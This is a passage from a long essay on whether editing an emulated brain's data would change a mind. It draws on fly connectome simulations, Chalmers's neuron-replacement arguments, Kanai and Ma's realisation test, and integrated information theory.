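One hobbyist's project shows how much such gaps can matter. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of the male map, using Shiu and colleagues' parameters, that receives images from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. The visual signals died out a few steps in from the eye because the model allows only spikes, whereas a real fly's cells at those stages pass on smoothly varying voltages. Neurons further along fired about once a second whatever the camera showed. The builder replaced the first stages with an ordinary image-processing program and fed its output directly into the simulated fly's motion-detecting neurons.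 The steering neurons then responded to movement. Rewiring the early stages would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the neuron equation that the simulator applied to every cell.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues presented a "digital sphinx", a simulated fly body controlled by the connectome of a nematode worm. The worm has only about 300 neurons, no legs, and a nervous system that evolved for wriggling.

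According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, sensors on the virtual fly body sent signals into the worm's simulated nervous system, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. Brunton's team trained this converter with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise its score, in this case for walking. With enough training, the hybrid walked like a fly.

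The worm's wiring contains no instructions for moving six legs, so the converter must have learned most of what walking required. It needed the worm network only to supply activity that varied enough to be useful. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who was not involved, suggests that builders of such models check whether a randomly connected network does just as well. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks a random network might also have produced Eon's walking fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon, too, used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon's own account mentions links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, much of the walking skill comes from outside the connectome. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

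The evidence that the wiring matters is stronger for the 2024 brain model, which was put through a version of Cowley's test (last row of the table above). When the connection strengths were shuffled, the response to sugar nearly always disappeared. The comparison somewhat favored the real wiring, because the strength of a synapse had been tuned to make that wiring respond well to sugar and apparently was not retuned for the shuffled versions. But the model had no trained network between the brain and MN9 that could make up for the wrong wiring.

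A convincing performance can therefore mislead someone who wants to edit an emulated mind. If a trained converter produces the behaviour, editing the brain may do nothing, or its effect may depend on the converter's quirks. Matched edits like those Shiu and colleagues made are a better test.

### A model that cannot learn

Shiu and colleagues' model has no learning rule, so its connection strengths would be the same after a thousand simulated tastes of sugar as before. Eon acknowledges that plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing" from its fly as well.

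A model like this can still change its state, sometimes lastingly. In the webcam simulation, a strong enough stimulus set off about 410 neurons that excited one another indefinitely at around 400 spikes a second, because simulated neurons cannot tire as real ones do. No connection strength changed, though, and resetting the voltages and inputs would have returned the model to its starting state.

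Only a person or another program can edit such a model's rules, whereas learning would arguably let the model modify itself.

The simulated fly that plays the shooting game Doom shows why a reward signal is not enough for learning. Its maker, software engineer Alex Wormuth, made damage in the game stimulate two dopamine neurons (Gizmodo, 2026). In living flies, dopamine helps change synapses during learning. But Shiu and colleagues' model treats a dopamine neuron as an ordinary excitatory one, so stimulating it would only raise the voltages of its targets. For the simulated fly to learn from the signal, a programmer has to add a rule by which dopamine changes connections, which the wiring map does not include. Wormuth said the fly had managed to kill an enemy, but he doubted it had learned that this was the aim.

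### Knowing which values to change

Finding the right values to edit was fairly easy for feeding, because biologists already knew which neurons sense sugar and which one, MN9, lifts the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues used the model to find the 200 neurons most active in response to sugar, then activated and silenced each in turn. They found 47 that responded to sugar and could make MN9 fire, and 14 of these were also needed for MN9's normal response.

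Simulating a brain can reveal possible edits that would be hard to guess from direct connections alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The first group activates the grooming neuron strongly and the second barely does, both in the model and in living flies. An editor who wanted the second group to trigger grooming might strengthen its 78 synapses. The model suggests that silencing three inhibitory neurons could also work, because the second group excites them and they inhibit the grooming neuron. Nobody had tried this in a fly when the paper appeared.

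Traits such as patience or a fear of dogs are much harder to edit than grooming. No known neuron plays the role for patience that MN9 plays for feeding, and a human brain has about 20 million times as many synapses as the fly model.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people might therefore not modify uploads much, at least at first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he compares emulating a brain to moving old software to a new computer by writing a program that imitates the old machine. Programmers can do that without understanding the old software, but they would need to understand it to improve it.

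This argument depends on people being able to make emulations without understanding them, as Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in "8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering" (2023) that neurons have so many peculiar mechanisms that copying them is very hard for anyone who doesn't know what those mechanisms are for. The webcam simulation gives Byrnes some support, since its builder got vision working by knowing what the early stages of the eye do and replacing them. If Byrnes is right, the people who make the first successful uploads would understand a good deal about how they work, and editors would be less ignorant than Hanson expects.

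The main reply to Hanson is that editors could experiment on copies, trying thousands of edits, keeping the ones that helped and deleting the rest. Doing this to a person's copies would raise serious questions of consent. Thompson's circuit is a good precedent, because random changes and selection produced a working design that nobody understood.

Trying every possible edit is not feasible, even for a fly. The webcam project's graphics card simulated a fly's nervous system at about 1.5 times real time, and Shiu and colleagues averaged each test over 30 simulated seconds. At those rates, one card could test the effect of silencing each of the model's 127,400 neurons individually in about a month, but testing every pair would take more than 5,000 years. Searches like Thompson's avoid testing every combination by building on partial successes, and modern learning algorithms can adjust millions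 of values at once.

An editor can use these methods without understanding the brain, but needs a reliable way to score the results. The methods can also find changes that raise the score without producing the intended ability. The Beat Saber fly, for example, did well on one song but could not play others. A score for patience would be much harder to design. If it counted how rarely someone complained while waiting, an edit that left the person too drowsy to care would score highly.

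## The case that editing the data changes a mind

The fly experiments concern behaviour. The main argument that editing an emulated human brain would also change a mind has four steps:

1. Minds depend on causal organisation. If the parts of two systems affect one another in the same way, the systems have the same kind of mental states, even if one consists of cells and the other of silicon.
2. A faithful emulation has the causal organisation of the brain it copies.
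3. Changing a simulated part changes the emulation's organisation in the same way that changing the real part would change the brain's.
4. So whenever the change to the brain would have altered the person's mind, the edit alters the emulated mind in the same way.

Step 4 includes the word "whenever" because step 1 doesn't imply that every difference in organisation makes a mental difference. Some edits might have no mental effect, just as swapping one version of the full-adder for the other leaves its sums unchanged. The argument's examples of changes that do matter come from ordinary brains, which anaesthetics, injuries and learning all alter.

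Step 1 states the functionalist view. Functionalists identify a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. Pain, for example, usually results from injury and leads to distress and attempts to escape. Functionalism falls between behaviourism, which ignores what happens inside, and theories that equate pain with one kind of brain activity, which seem to rule out pain in creatures with very different brains.

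Biological theorists of consciousness deny step 1. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) hold in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* that only a living body that maintains itself can have experiences, so even a perfect functional copy of a brain would have none. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can entirely rule out such a view. But he also thinks sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, which he counts as a difficulty for it.

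Other critics reject step 2. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that silicon could reproduce a brain's organisation at all. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that a computation exists only for someone who interprets a machine's physical states as symbols. If so, the computer would have the brain's organisation only in its programmers' description. Supporters of IIT also reject step 2, because they look for the relevant organisation in the chips.

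Hardly anyone rejects step 3 in general, but it fails for any emulation that leaves out something important, as the fly model apparently left out neuropeptides.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known defence of step 1 is Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation in terms of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. His principle of organisational invariance is that any system with the same organisation as a conscious one, at a fine enough level, has exactly similar experiences. The level is fine enough if it determines everything the system is able and disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

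An emulation's database and rules amount to a list of this kind. To have the same experiences, the two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since a sleeping twin could share someone's organisation without sharing their experiences. Editing an emulation's state can therefore change what the emulated person experiences without changing any rule.

Chalmers intends the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that a silicon copy without experience is conceivable, but thinks no such copy could exist in the actual world. Opponents had tried to refute functionalism with strange examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organising itself to do the work of a brain's neurons, and John Searle imagined a brain made of water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for 10^11 neurons to produce consciousness, and yet they do. Since both sides were relying on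 intuition, he looked for an argument that would decide between them.

He imagines watching a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They then replace its neighbour, and continue until no neurons remain. His behaviour stays the same throughout. If the final system, which he calls Robot, experiences nothing, then his experience must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

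If Chalmers's consciousness disappeared suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between vivid experience and none. Surgeons could turn his consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron in and out, and Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a jump. If it disappeared gradually, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see only a tepid pink and hear only a distant rumble. But Joe has the same organisation as the original Chalmers, so he sincerely reports bright red uniforms and a terrible noise. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. People's experience also fades as they fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Chalmers concludes that the qualia probably don't fade, in which case Robot is conscious.

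Searle had suggested that such a patient might realise he was going blind and be unable to stop his voice from describing what was in front of him. Chalmers answers that this new thought would need some process to carry it. Every process in the patient's head has the same organisation as when he was enjoying the game, so there is no extra process to carry the panic.

The fading argument leaves open whether Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. To address this, Chalmers uses the "dancing qualia" argument, in which he divides the replacement into ten equal stages. If red has become blue by the end, the experiences at two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although only a tenth of the brain differs between them. Surgeons could install a silicon version of that tenth beside the neurons and add a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would make the uniforms change colour back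 and forth in front of the patient, who would notice nothing because the organisation would be the same either way. Chalmers at first thought this the more powerful of the two arguments, but Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that he now prefers the fading argument.

A brain whose neurons have been replaced by chips is still rather different from an emulation, in which one computer does the work of every neuron. Chalmers addresses this difference by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. If the records still affect one another in the original pattern, the same reasoning suggests that the experiences continue, though the person doing the work need not have them. An emulation on an ordinary computer resembles this last case,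 with a processor in place of the person and memory in place of the records. Editing the emulation's data would correspond to altering those records.

### Do these arguments assume what they set out to prove?

Seth reports Block's objection that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on living tissue, it changes as the tissue disappears. The patient might not notice, because a person's experience can change without their experiencing the change. Chalmers might answer that he has only shown how much his opponents must accept. He says that the arguments are not conclusive and that an opponent can still accept fading qualia, though that position has drawbacks.

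The strength of Chalmers's argument depends on how implausible Joe is. Chalmers says that people can be badly wrong about their own experience when something is wrong with their thinking, as in patients who are blind and deny it, but that Joe has no such fault. Mogensen describes Block's reply that Joe's introspection has failed completely, which would naturally count as a fault. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by judging health by functional organisation, but the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters. This objection seems correct, although Mogensen suspects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument, since there is obviously something bizarre about Joe.

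Carrying out the experiment would not settle whether experience changes. Chalmers expects that he would report a constant red and become even more convinced of his view. But if the chips do exactly what his neurons did, he would give that report whether or not his experience changed. Bekkers and Ciaunica make the opposite prediction and face the same problem. They predict that the patient's thoughts would come to feel mechanical or foreign while behaviour stayed the same, and they offer this as a testable prediction, which a patient's report of no change would count against. But complaining about foreign thoughts is behaviour, so a patient with perfect chips would never complain, even if the thoughts did feel foreign.

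Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden and fading qualia. Suppose an experience is a brain-wide pattern of neural activity, much as water is H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern remains, but it becomes less clear whether it is still *brain* activity, because nobody could say exactly how many neurons a brain needs. For someone in Joe's position, there would be no definite answer to whether he has the original vivid experience, and he would definitely have no other. He is therefore not mistaking pink for red, and no single neuron marks where his consciousness ends. This works if consciousness has vague boundaries and experiences belong to the activity of the whole brain. Both assumptions are controversial, and it is hard to imagine a headache that neither definitely exists nor definitely doesn't. Still, Mogensen's account shows that someone could reject functionalism without accepting Joe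 as Chalmers describes him.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that the chips are possible. Seth gives one of Cao's examples, nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. In another example, some neurons apparently fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals are also part of their metabolism. If only a neuron can do everything a neuron does, organisational invariance could be true and still not apply to silicon.

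An emulation could represent nitric oxide as stored concentrations, but it might need an enormous number of them. Seth asks more generally whether brains have any level of description that is "causally closed". A level is closed if, once its variables are set, knowing finer detail wouldn't improve predictions of what happens at that level. Engineers design computers to have such levels, but there was no selection pressure for brains to have them. If synapses and spikes don't form a closed level, doubling a synapse's strength would have no definite effect until someone also specified the underlying chemistry.

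### When a simulation has a brain's organisation

Even if Chalmers is right about step 1, steps 2 and 3 require an account of what it takes for a computer to have the same organisation as a brain. Kanai and Ma (2026) give an unusually exact account in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They distinguish three relations that people often treat as one and call "simulation".

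- **External simulation** requires only an observer who reads one system's states as representing another's. A forecaster, for instance, reads numbers in a computer as air pressures.
- **Implementation** requires the physical states to change as the computation says they should, for all the relevant inputs and disturbances and not only during one recorded run.
- **Intrinsic realisation** also requires those states to be the system's own. Each must make a difference to what the system does next, whatever anyone calls it.

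Kanai and Ma think that only intrinsic realisation matters for consciousness, assuming that consciousness depends on computation at all. To test for it, they compare what happens when someone intervenes in each system. Let s be a state of the brain, a an intervention such as silencing a neuron, and u an input from outside. Δ_B gives the brain's next state and Δ_M the machine's. The function h translates brain states into machine states, while a′ and u′ are the machine's versions of the intervention and the input. The condition is:

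h(Δ_B(s, a, u)) = Δ_M(h(s), a′, u′)

On the left, the experimenter intervenes in the brain, waits for its next state and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates first, makes the matching intervention in the machine and waits for its next state. Both procedures must give the same result for every relevant state, intervention and input. Readings from the inner parts must also match over time. If a mind depends partly on a body or its surroundings, the machine needs counterparts of those too.

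Their worked example has only two parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. There is one input, u, and the output is x. At every step the values change by these rules:

x' = y  and  y' = x XOR u

If x starts at 1, y starts at 0 and the input stays at 0, the two values keep swapping, so the output switches on and off. If someone instead sets y to 1 at the start, both values stay at 1 and the output stays on.

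| Step | x and y, undisturbed | Output | x and y after setting y to 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Suppose a computer has one register, or small memory cell, for x and another for y, and updates them by the same rules. The original system starts with x at 1 and y at 0. Setting y to 1 in that system and waiting one step leaves both variables at 1, which translates into two registers that both hold 1. Translating the starting state first gives registers holding 1 and 0, and setting the second to 1 and waiting one step also leaves both holding 1. The results also match from every other starting state, so this machine passes.

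A second machine stores only the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs, so its output is always the same as the first machine's. But it has no cell corresponding to y. A table covering ten steps has 2,047 entries, including one for the output before any input. In the first machine, setting y to 1 at the start reverses the output after every odd number of steps, whatever the inputs. To reproduce that change in the table, an editor would have to rewrite 682 entries, and would need to know the original rules to work out which ones. Even then, there would be nowhere in the table to look up the current value of y. The table therefore fails the test. Kanai and Ma use similar reasoning to distinguish the first machine from an "unfolded" circuit that never reuses its parts.

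The simulated half-adder also used tables, but each described a single gate, whereas the table that fails here records only the behaviour of the whole system. An emulated brain could use tables for any number of its neurons and still pass, as long as the tables interact as the neurons do.

Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends on this kind of structure, two systems that share it have the same conscious properties. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They assume step 1, so the result doesn't support it, but it clarifies what steps 2 and 3 would require. They leave open whether an ordinary computer could meet the requirement for a human brain. They also have no rule for choosing the right level of detail, so a machine might match a brain at the level of neurons but not at the level of molecules.

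### What the test implies about edits

Setting y to 1 is a state edit, which Kanai and Ma would call an intervention. The edit doesn't change the structure, because a full description of the structure already includes what happens when someone sets y to 1. If a mind depended on this structure, the edit would change the mind's current state but not the rules by which it works.

Suppose an editor changes a rule instead, replacing XOR with OR so that y' = x OR u. Under the original rule, a single input of 1 at the starting state turns both values to 0 and stops the blinking. Under the new rule, no sequence of inputs can stop it. The edited machine therefore no longer matches the original system. The right comparison is with an original system that someone has altered in the same way, which the edited machine matches exactly.

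The boundary between the two cases isn't perfectly sharp. Kanai and Ma count lesions and clamps, which hold a part at a fixed value, as interventions, so one could describe a lasting change as either a long intervention in the old structure or the start of a new structure. The choice makes little difference to the argument, because either way the edited emulation has to match a brain with the corresponding change.

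Shiu and colleagues ran roughly this test when they silenced neurons in the fly model and in living flies, although they measured behaviour rather than the activity of every part. An emulation could match an unedited brain well and still fail after an untested edit.

Since no emulation would match a brain perfectly, Kanai and Ma add an approximate version, in which a mismatch of size ε in organisation produces a difference in experience of at most L × ε, for some constant L. They assume that such a constant exists. Without one, even if an emulation were very accurate by every engineering measure, a slightly misjudged edit could drastically change what the person feels.

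The test also implies that editing a file doesn't always change a mind. Kanai and Ma point out that a stored connectome doesn't do anything, so it can't realise a brain's dynamics. Rewriting a backup that isn't running changes no mind at that moment, but it determines what kind of mind there will be if someone later runs the file.

### Can any object run any program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object has every computational organisation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument using a rock and a program that alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock's exact physical state never repeats, partly because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. If we call its condition during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its condition during the others "B",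 the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires. The same method works for any program that takes no input, however long, so if running the right program were enough for a mind, rocks would have minds.

Searle reached a similar conclusion, and Lerchner makes a related argument. In one of Lerchner's examples, which Ma and Kanai discuss in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), different people could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Lerchner's view allows for consciousness in non-biological systems, but not as a result of computation. On that view, adding more detail to an emulation would never make it conscious.

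If these critics were right about all computational organisation, editing an emulated mind would be absurdly easy. Someone could turn a rock's calm mind into an anxious one by writing a new list of labels, without touching the rock.

Chalmers replies that a program specifies what would happen as well as what does. If the rock really implemented the alternating program, it would go on to state B whenever anything put it into state A. A passing truck could break the pattern, and nothing about the rock would restore it. The labels also don't cover states that the program has but didn't enter during those seven minutes.

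Chalmers shows that this reply is not enough by itself. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings satisfies the "would" conditions for any program without inputs. Programs with inputs are only somewhat harder to fake. One device might always output 0, while another checks whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If the first device has a dial and records its inputs, there is a labelling on which it implements the second device's program.

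Chalmers traces the claim that a rock can run any program to treating a machine's whole state as a single item. He proposes describing the state as a list of parts that can vary independently. Each part must occupy its own physical region and respond to the others as the program specifies. A rock doesn't have billions of parts that interact like neurons, and labelling its states differently can't supply them.

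Independent variation also makes editing possible. When an editor changes one stored synapse and the rest of the emulation responds as the model predicts, the edit shows that the synapse has its own causal role. It has that role whatever anyone calls it, as in the relabelled half-adder. Ma and Kanai answer Lerchner with this argument.

Some philosophers object to the idea that things that never happen can affect what someone experiences now. Tim Maudlin asks whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change or remove the system's present experience. It seems that it couldn't, since everything that actually happens would be the same. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes the same kind of objection to Chalmers. Kanai and Ma answer that possible responses count only if they belong to parts that are helping to produce the current state. Unlike an idle backup device,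 the register for y meets this requirement, because the machine reads and rewrites it at every step.

Taken strictly, that answer might exclude too much. A synapse that helps to store a childhood memory may have no effect all afternoon. If an editor weakens it at noon, the emulated person's experience at noon presumably doesn't change, but the person may be unable to recall the memory if someone asks. It seems reasonable to say that the edit changed the mind at noon, because minds include memories and abilities that are not in use. Maudlin's objection is a serious problem for claims about present experience, but less of a problem for the claim that editing the data can change a mind.

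### Substrate independence still requires a substrate

Functionalists claim only that more than one material could support a mind. The phrase "substrate independence" can wrongly suggest that a mind needs no machine at all. Seth prefers "substrate flexibility", since even people who think silicon could support a mind needn't think every material could. Kanai and Ma describe their view as "not substrate-blind". A machine needs stable states that affect one another in the right way, and if consciousness depends on energy flow or exact timing, the machine needs those too.

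An editor who rewrites the data still relies on the hardware that stores and reads it. On the functionalist view, moving the emulation to another computer would preserve the mind only if that computer implemented the same functional organisation.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2018) takes a position between functionalism and its biological critics. Özkural expects a simulated brain's experience to keep the logical structure of human experience but have a different "texture", much as a digital copy of a 35mm film has the same scenes in a different medium. The simulated person would not remember the old texture, because recalling a scene would recreate it in the new one. If Özkural is right, editing the data could change what an emulated person sees or remembers, but restoring the original texture would require different hardware.

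## The case that editing the data changes no mind

Some critics go further than Özkural and think an editor couldn't change an emulated person's experience at all. A technician might edit an emulation until it reported calm instead of terror, but on their views nobody felt either. These critics can accept that the edit changed the emulation's behaviour, and even its intelligence or stored facts. They disagree among themselves about what an ordinary computer lacks, and so about what an editor would have to change instead.

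### How IIT measures consciousness

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires a conscious system to be physically integrated, and functional integration is not enough.

IIT starts from features that its supporters find in every experience. An experience exists for the person who has it, is specific and structured, and has definite limits. It is also unified, so nobody sees the left half of a scene separately from the right. Supporters then ask how the parts of a physical system would have to affect one another for the system to have the same features.

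*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation, which starts with a table giving the probability of moving from each possible state of the system to each possible next state. Researchers then work out how much of the system's influence on itself would be lost if they cut it into parts, and look for the cut that loses the least. The influence lost through that cut is the system's integrated information, φs.

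Suppose a system has two units, x and y, and each copies the other's value at every step. If x is 1 now, y will certainly be 1 at the next step. If someone cuts the link from x to y and feeds y random signals instead, the chance falls to a half. Cutting the link from y to x has a similar effect on x, so φs is above zero. Now suppose y still copies x, but x's value doesn't depend on y. Cutting off signals from y to x then changes nothing, so φs is zero. Any network whose signals travel only forwards scores zero for the same reason, however complicated its behaviour.

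Supporters of IIT use φs to decide which things are conscious. A set of units forms a "complex" if its φs is higher than that of any set it overlaps with, and each complex is a separate subject. The amount of consciousness in a complex is a different quantity, Φ:

Φ = (sum of all φ_d) + (sum of all φ_r)

Each φ_d measures how irreducibly one group of units within the complex affects the complex and is affected by it. Each φ_r measures an overlap between these causes and effects. The resulting pattern, called the cause-effect structure, is supposed to determine both what the experience is like and how much of it there is.

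The evidence for IIT comes from brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people can be conscious without it. Marshall and colleagues explain that its circuits are separate modules in which signals mostly travel forwards. During a seizure, the neurons are highly connected but all fire together, which leaves the brain with few distinct states, and consciousness may disappear. Doctors can also reliably distinguish conscious from unconscious patients by stimulating the brain magnetically and measuring the complexity of its electrical response. IIT's supporters predicted the balance of variety and integration that this test measures, although many newer theories now claim to explain it too.

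### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a system of four on-off units and to a stored-program computer that simulates it. The four units, P, Q, R and S, affect one another directly. In the computer, four memory cells hold the simulated values of P, Q, R and S, and other units store the original system's rule as a program. A selector combines the current values with the program to find the next ones, and a clock controls when the four cells update. The simulated values go through the same sequence of states as the original system for as long as both run.

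The table gives the results as Marshall and colleagues report them.

| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for one step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | High for its size | 6 or less |

The 24 small scores don't add up to one larger mind, because IIT treats each complex as a separate subject. The computer breaks up into separate complexes because of its bottlenecks. P and Q affect each other directly in the original, but in the computer the cells that stand for them interact only through a few central parts.

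The researchers then had the computer simulate a different system, whose four units follow a pattern called Rule 110. Each unit's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours', according to the eight-bit truth table 01101110. The new system's own cause-effect structure was very different from the first system's, but the computer's structures remained simple and much the same as before. Four on-off units have 16 possible states, each with a four-bit next state, so an editor could turn one simulation into the other by changing at most 64 bits.

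### What IIT implies about edits

If the same is true of a brain emulation on an ordinary computer, reprogramming the computer changes what it does but not necessarily what it experiences, if it experiences anything. An edit might remove a phobia from the emulated person's behaviour without removing any fear, because the simulation never produced fear.

The edit could still make some difference to the small complexes, because cause-effect structure depends on a system's current state and the edit changes the charges in memory. But the difference would have nothing to do with phobias. Deleting a phone number might affect the computer's fragments of experience just as much as deleting a lifelong phobia. Conversely, an engineer could move the same program to differently connected hardware and change the experience enormously without changing any output.

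Chandaria and colleagues explain that the feedback loops between an emulated brain's simulated neurons don't count under IIT, because the theory is about how the machine's physical components constrain one another. IIT allows units larger than a single logic gate, made of many components over many steps, but each must itself be integrated, so researchers can't simply treat each simulated neuron as a unit. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails to match the original at these larger scales, partly because the groups that qualify as units don't correspond to what the computer is simulating.

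A human brain is far larger than the four-unit example, and nobody can calculate φs exactly for a large system with arbitrary connections. The conclusion about brain emulations therefore rests on the claim that a bigger computer of the same design would have the same bottlenecks. That seems right for a machine with one central processor and a longer program, but it is less obvious for a data centre with many thousands of processors exchanging signals. Findlay and colleagues say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate the brain's neurons without replicating experience.

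### Could an experiment show that IIT is right?

The neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and his colleagues argued in "The unfolding argument" (2019) that theories like IIT are either false or untestable. They started from the fact, accepted by supporters of IIT, that for any network with feedback, engineers can design one without it that gives the same outputs over a limited number of steps. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi gave an example in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), an earlier statement of IIT. They replaced a network's feedback with chains of units that pass old values forwards, one unit for each past step, and matched the original's behaviour for at least four steps. According to IIT, the original is conscious and the version without feedback is a "zombie".

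Researchers learn what people experience from what those people say and do, and an unfolded copy of a person would say and do the same things. If researchers believe the copy's reports, IIT is wrong about it. If they don't, it is unclear why they should believe the ordinary people whose reports they used to support IIT. The argument is also a problem for functionalists who care about internal organisation. Kanai and Ma's realisation condition, for example, distinguishes a machine with feedback from its unfolded copy, so no report could confirm their view of the copy either.

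Naotsugu Tsuchiya and two colleagues answered in 2019 with a paper whose title calls for going "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) defends IIT in a similar way. It argues that consciousness depends on what a system is, and that because systems with different structures can do the same things, behaviour alone can't show which are conscious. Marshall and colleagues add that researchers can test IIT on healthy adults, who are certainly conscious, and extend it to machines only once it has done well in those tests.

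The evidence from the cerebellum and sleep answers the charge that IIT is completely untestable, since the theory could have failed on either. It gives much less support to the theory's conclusions about emulations. Brain structure and function go together in healthy adults, and Marshall and colleagues suspect that evolution is the reason. Tests on people therefore can't easily show which of the two matters for consciousness, and an emulation has the function without the structure.

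One of IIT's most distinctive predictions is that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could fire, and stops contributing if someone disables it. If the neuron would have stayed silent anyway, disabling it makes no difference to any other neuron, so the person would say exactly the same things. On IIT, editing an unused memory in a living brain could therefore alter experience immediately without the person being able to report it, though most people would expect such an edit to leave present experience alone.

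### Neuron replacement and self-knowledge

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan criticises IIT's rejection of functionalism, using variations on the thought experiment of replacing a brain neuron by neuron. He also sees a tension in how the theory treats self-knowledge.

IIT begins with facts that its supporters consider impossible to doubt, such as that their experience exists and is unified. Suppose surgeons secretly replaced a supporter's brain with a digital simulation overnight. In the morning the patient would insist as firmly as ever that these facts were beyond doubt. If IIT is right about digital computers, the patient would be wrong. So conviction alone can't show that anyone is right about these facts.

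Supporters can answer that people know these facts by having experiences, not by feeling convinced or saying certain words, and that the digital patient only produces the words. This answer is consistent, but it makes what people say poor evidence of what they experience, which is awkward for researchers who test the theory by asking people about their experiences.

Supporters of IIT could accept some versions of the replacement story. If each chip replaces one neuron and sends signals along the same routes, the cause-effect structure might survive, as long as each chip is integrated enough to count as a unit. They would disagree with Chalmers about the later stage, when one tiny person takes over everybody's job, because the direct connections then disappear even though the behaviour stays the same. Consciousness could also end abruptly at that stage. As the connections disappear, the φs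 of the whole falls, and once some part has a higher φs, the whole stops being a complex. Chalmers thought such a sudden jump implausible, but IIT does have a rule for determining where it would happen.

### Hardware that IIT could accept

IIT doesn't require living tissue for consciousness. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, Tononi and Christof Koch think that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, but that an emulation on a conventional computer would not be, even if it had the same abilities. *What we are is more than what we do* also allows for a conscious silicon brain.

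In such devices, which engineers call "neuromorphic", each artificial neuron has its own circuit and sends signals directly to the others, so strengthening a synapse changes how strongly one physical part affects another. Editing the representation and modifying the substrate could then be the same act, much as loading new data into an FPGA reroutes its signals. If IIT is right, an editor could change an experience by typing in a new number, because the number would control a physical connection. But if a manufacturer saved space by having one circuit simulate a thousand neurons in turn, the bottleneck would return.

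Marshall and colleagues propose analysing a small neuromorphic computer while it simulates another system. They say the computer might have hardly any cause-effect structure, a rich structure that matches the simulated system's, or a rich structure unrelated to the simulation. The last result would be the most worrying for someone editing an emulation, because an edit meant to relieve an emulated person's pain might make the person behave as if it were relieved while changing the hardware's actual experience in some unrelated way, possibly for the worse.

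IIT's emphasis on physical connections also has strange results for simpler devices. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, even though it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this. His view implies that engineers could create or destroy a great deal of experience by rewiring a useless grid, and many people would sooner give up the theory than accept that.

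### Chips that must follow their specification

*The case for neurons* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2024) argues against consciousness on today's chips without relying on IIT or any other particular theory. Its main assumption is that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that a conscious system develops differently than it would without consciousness.

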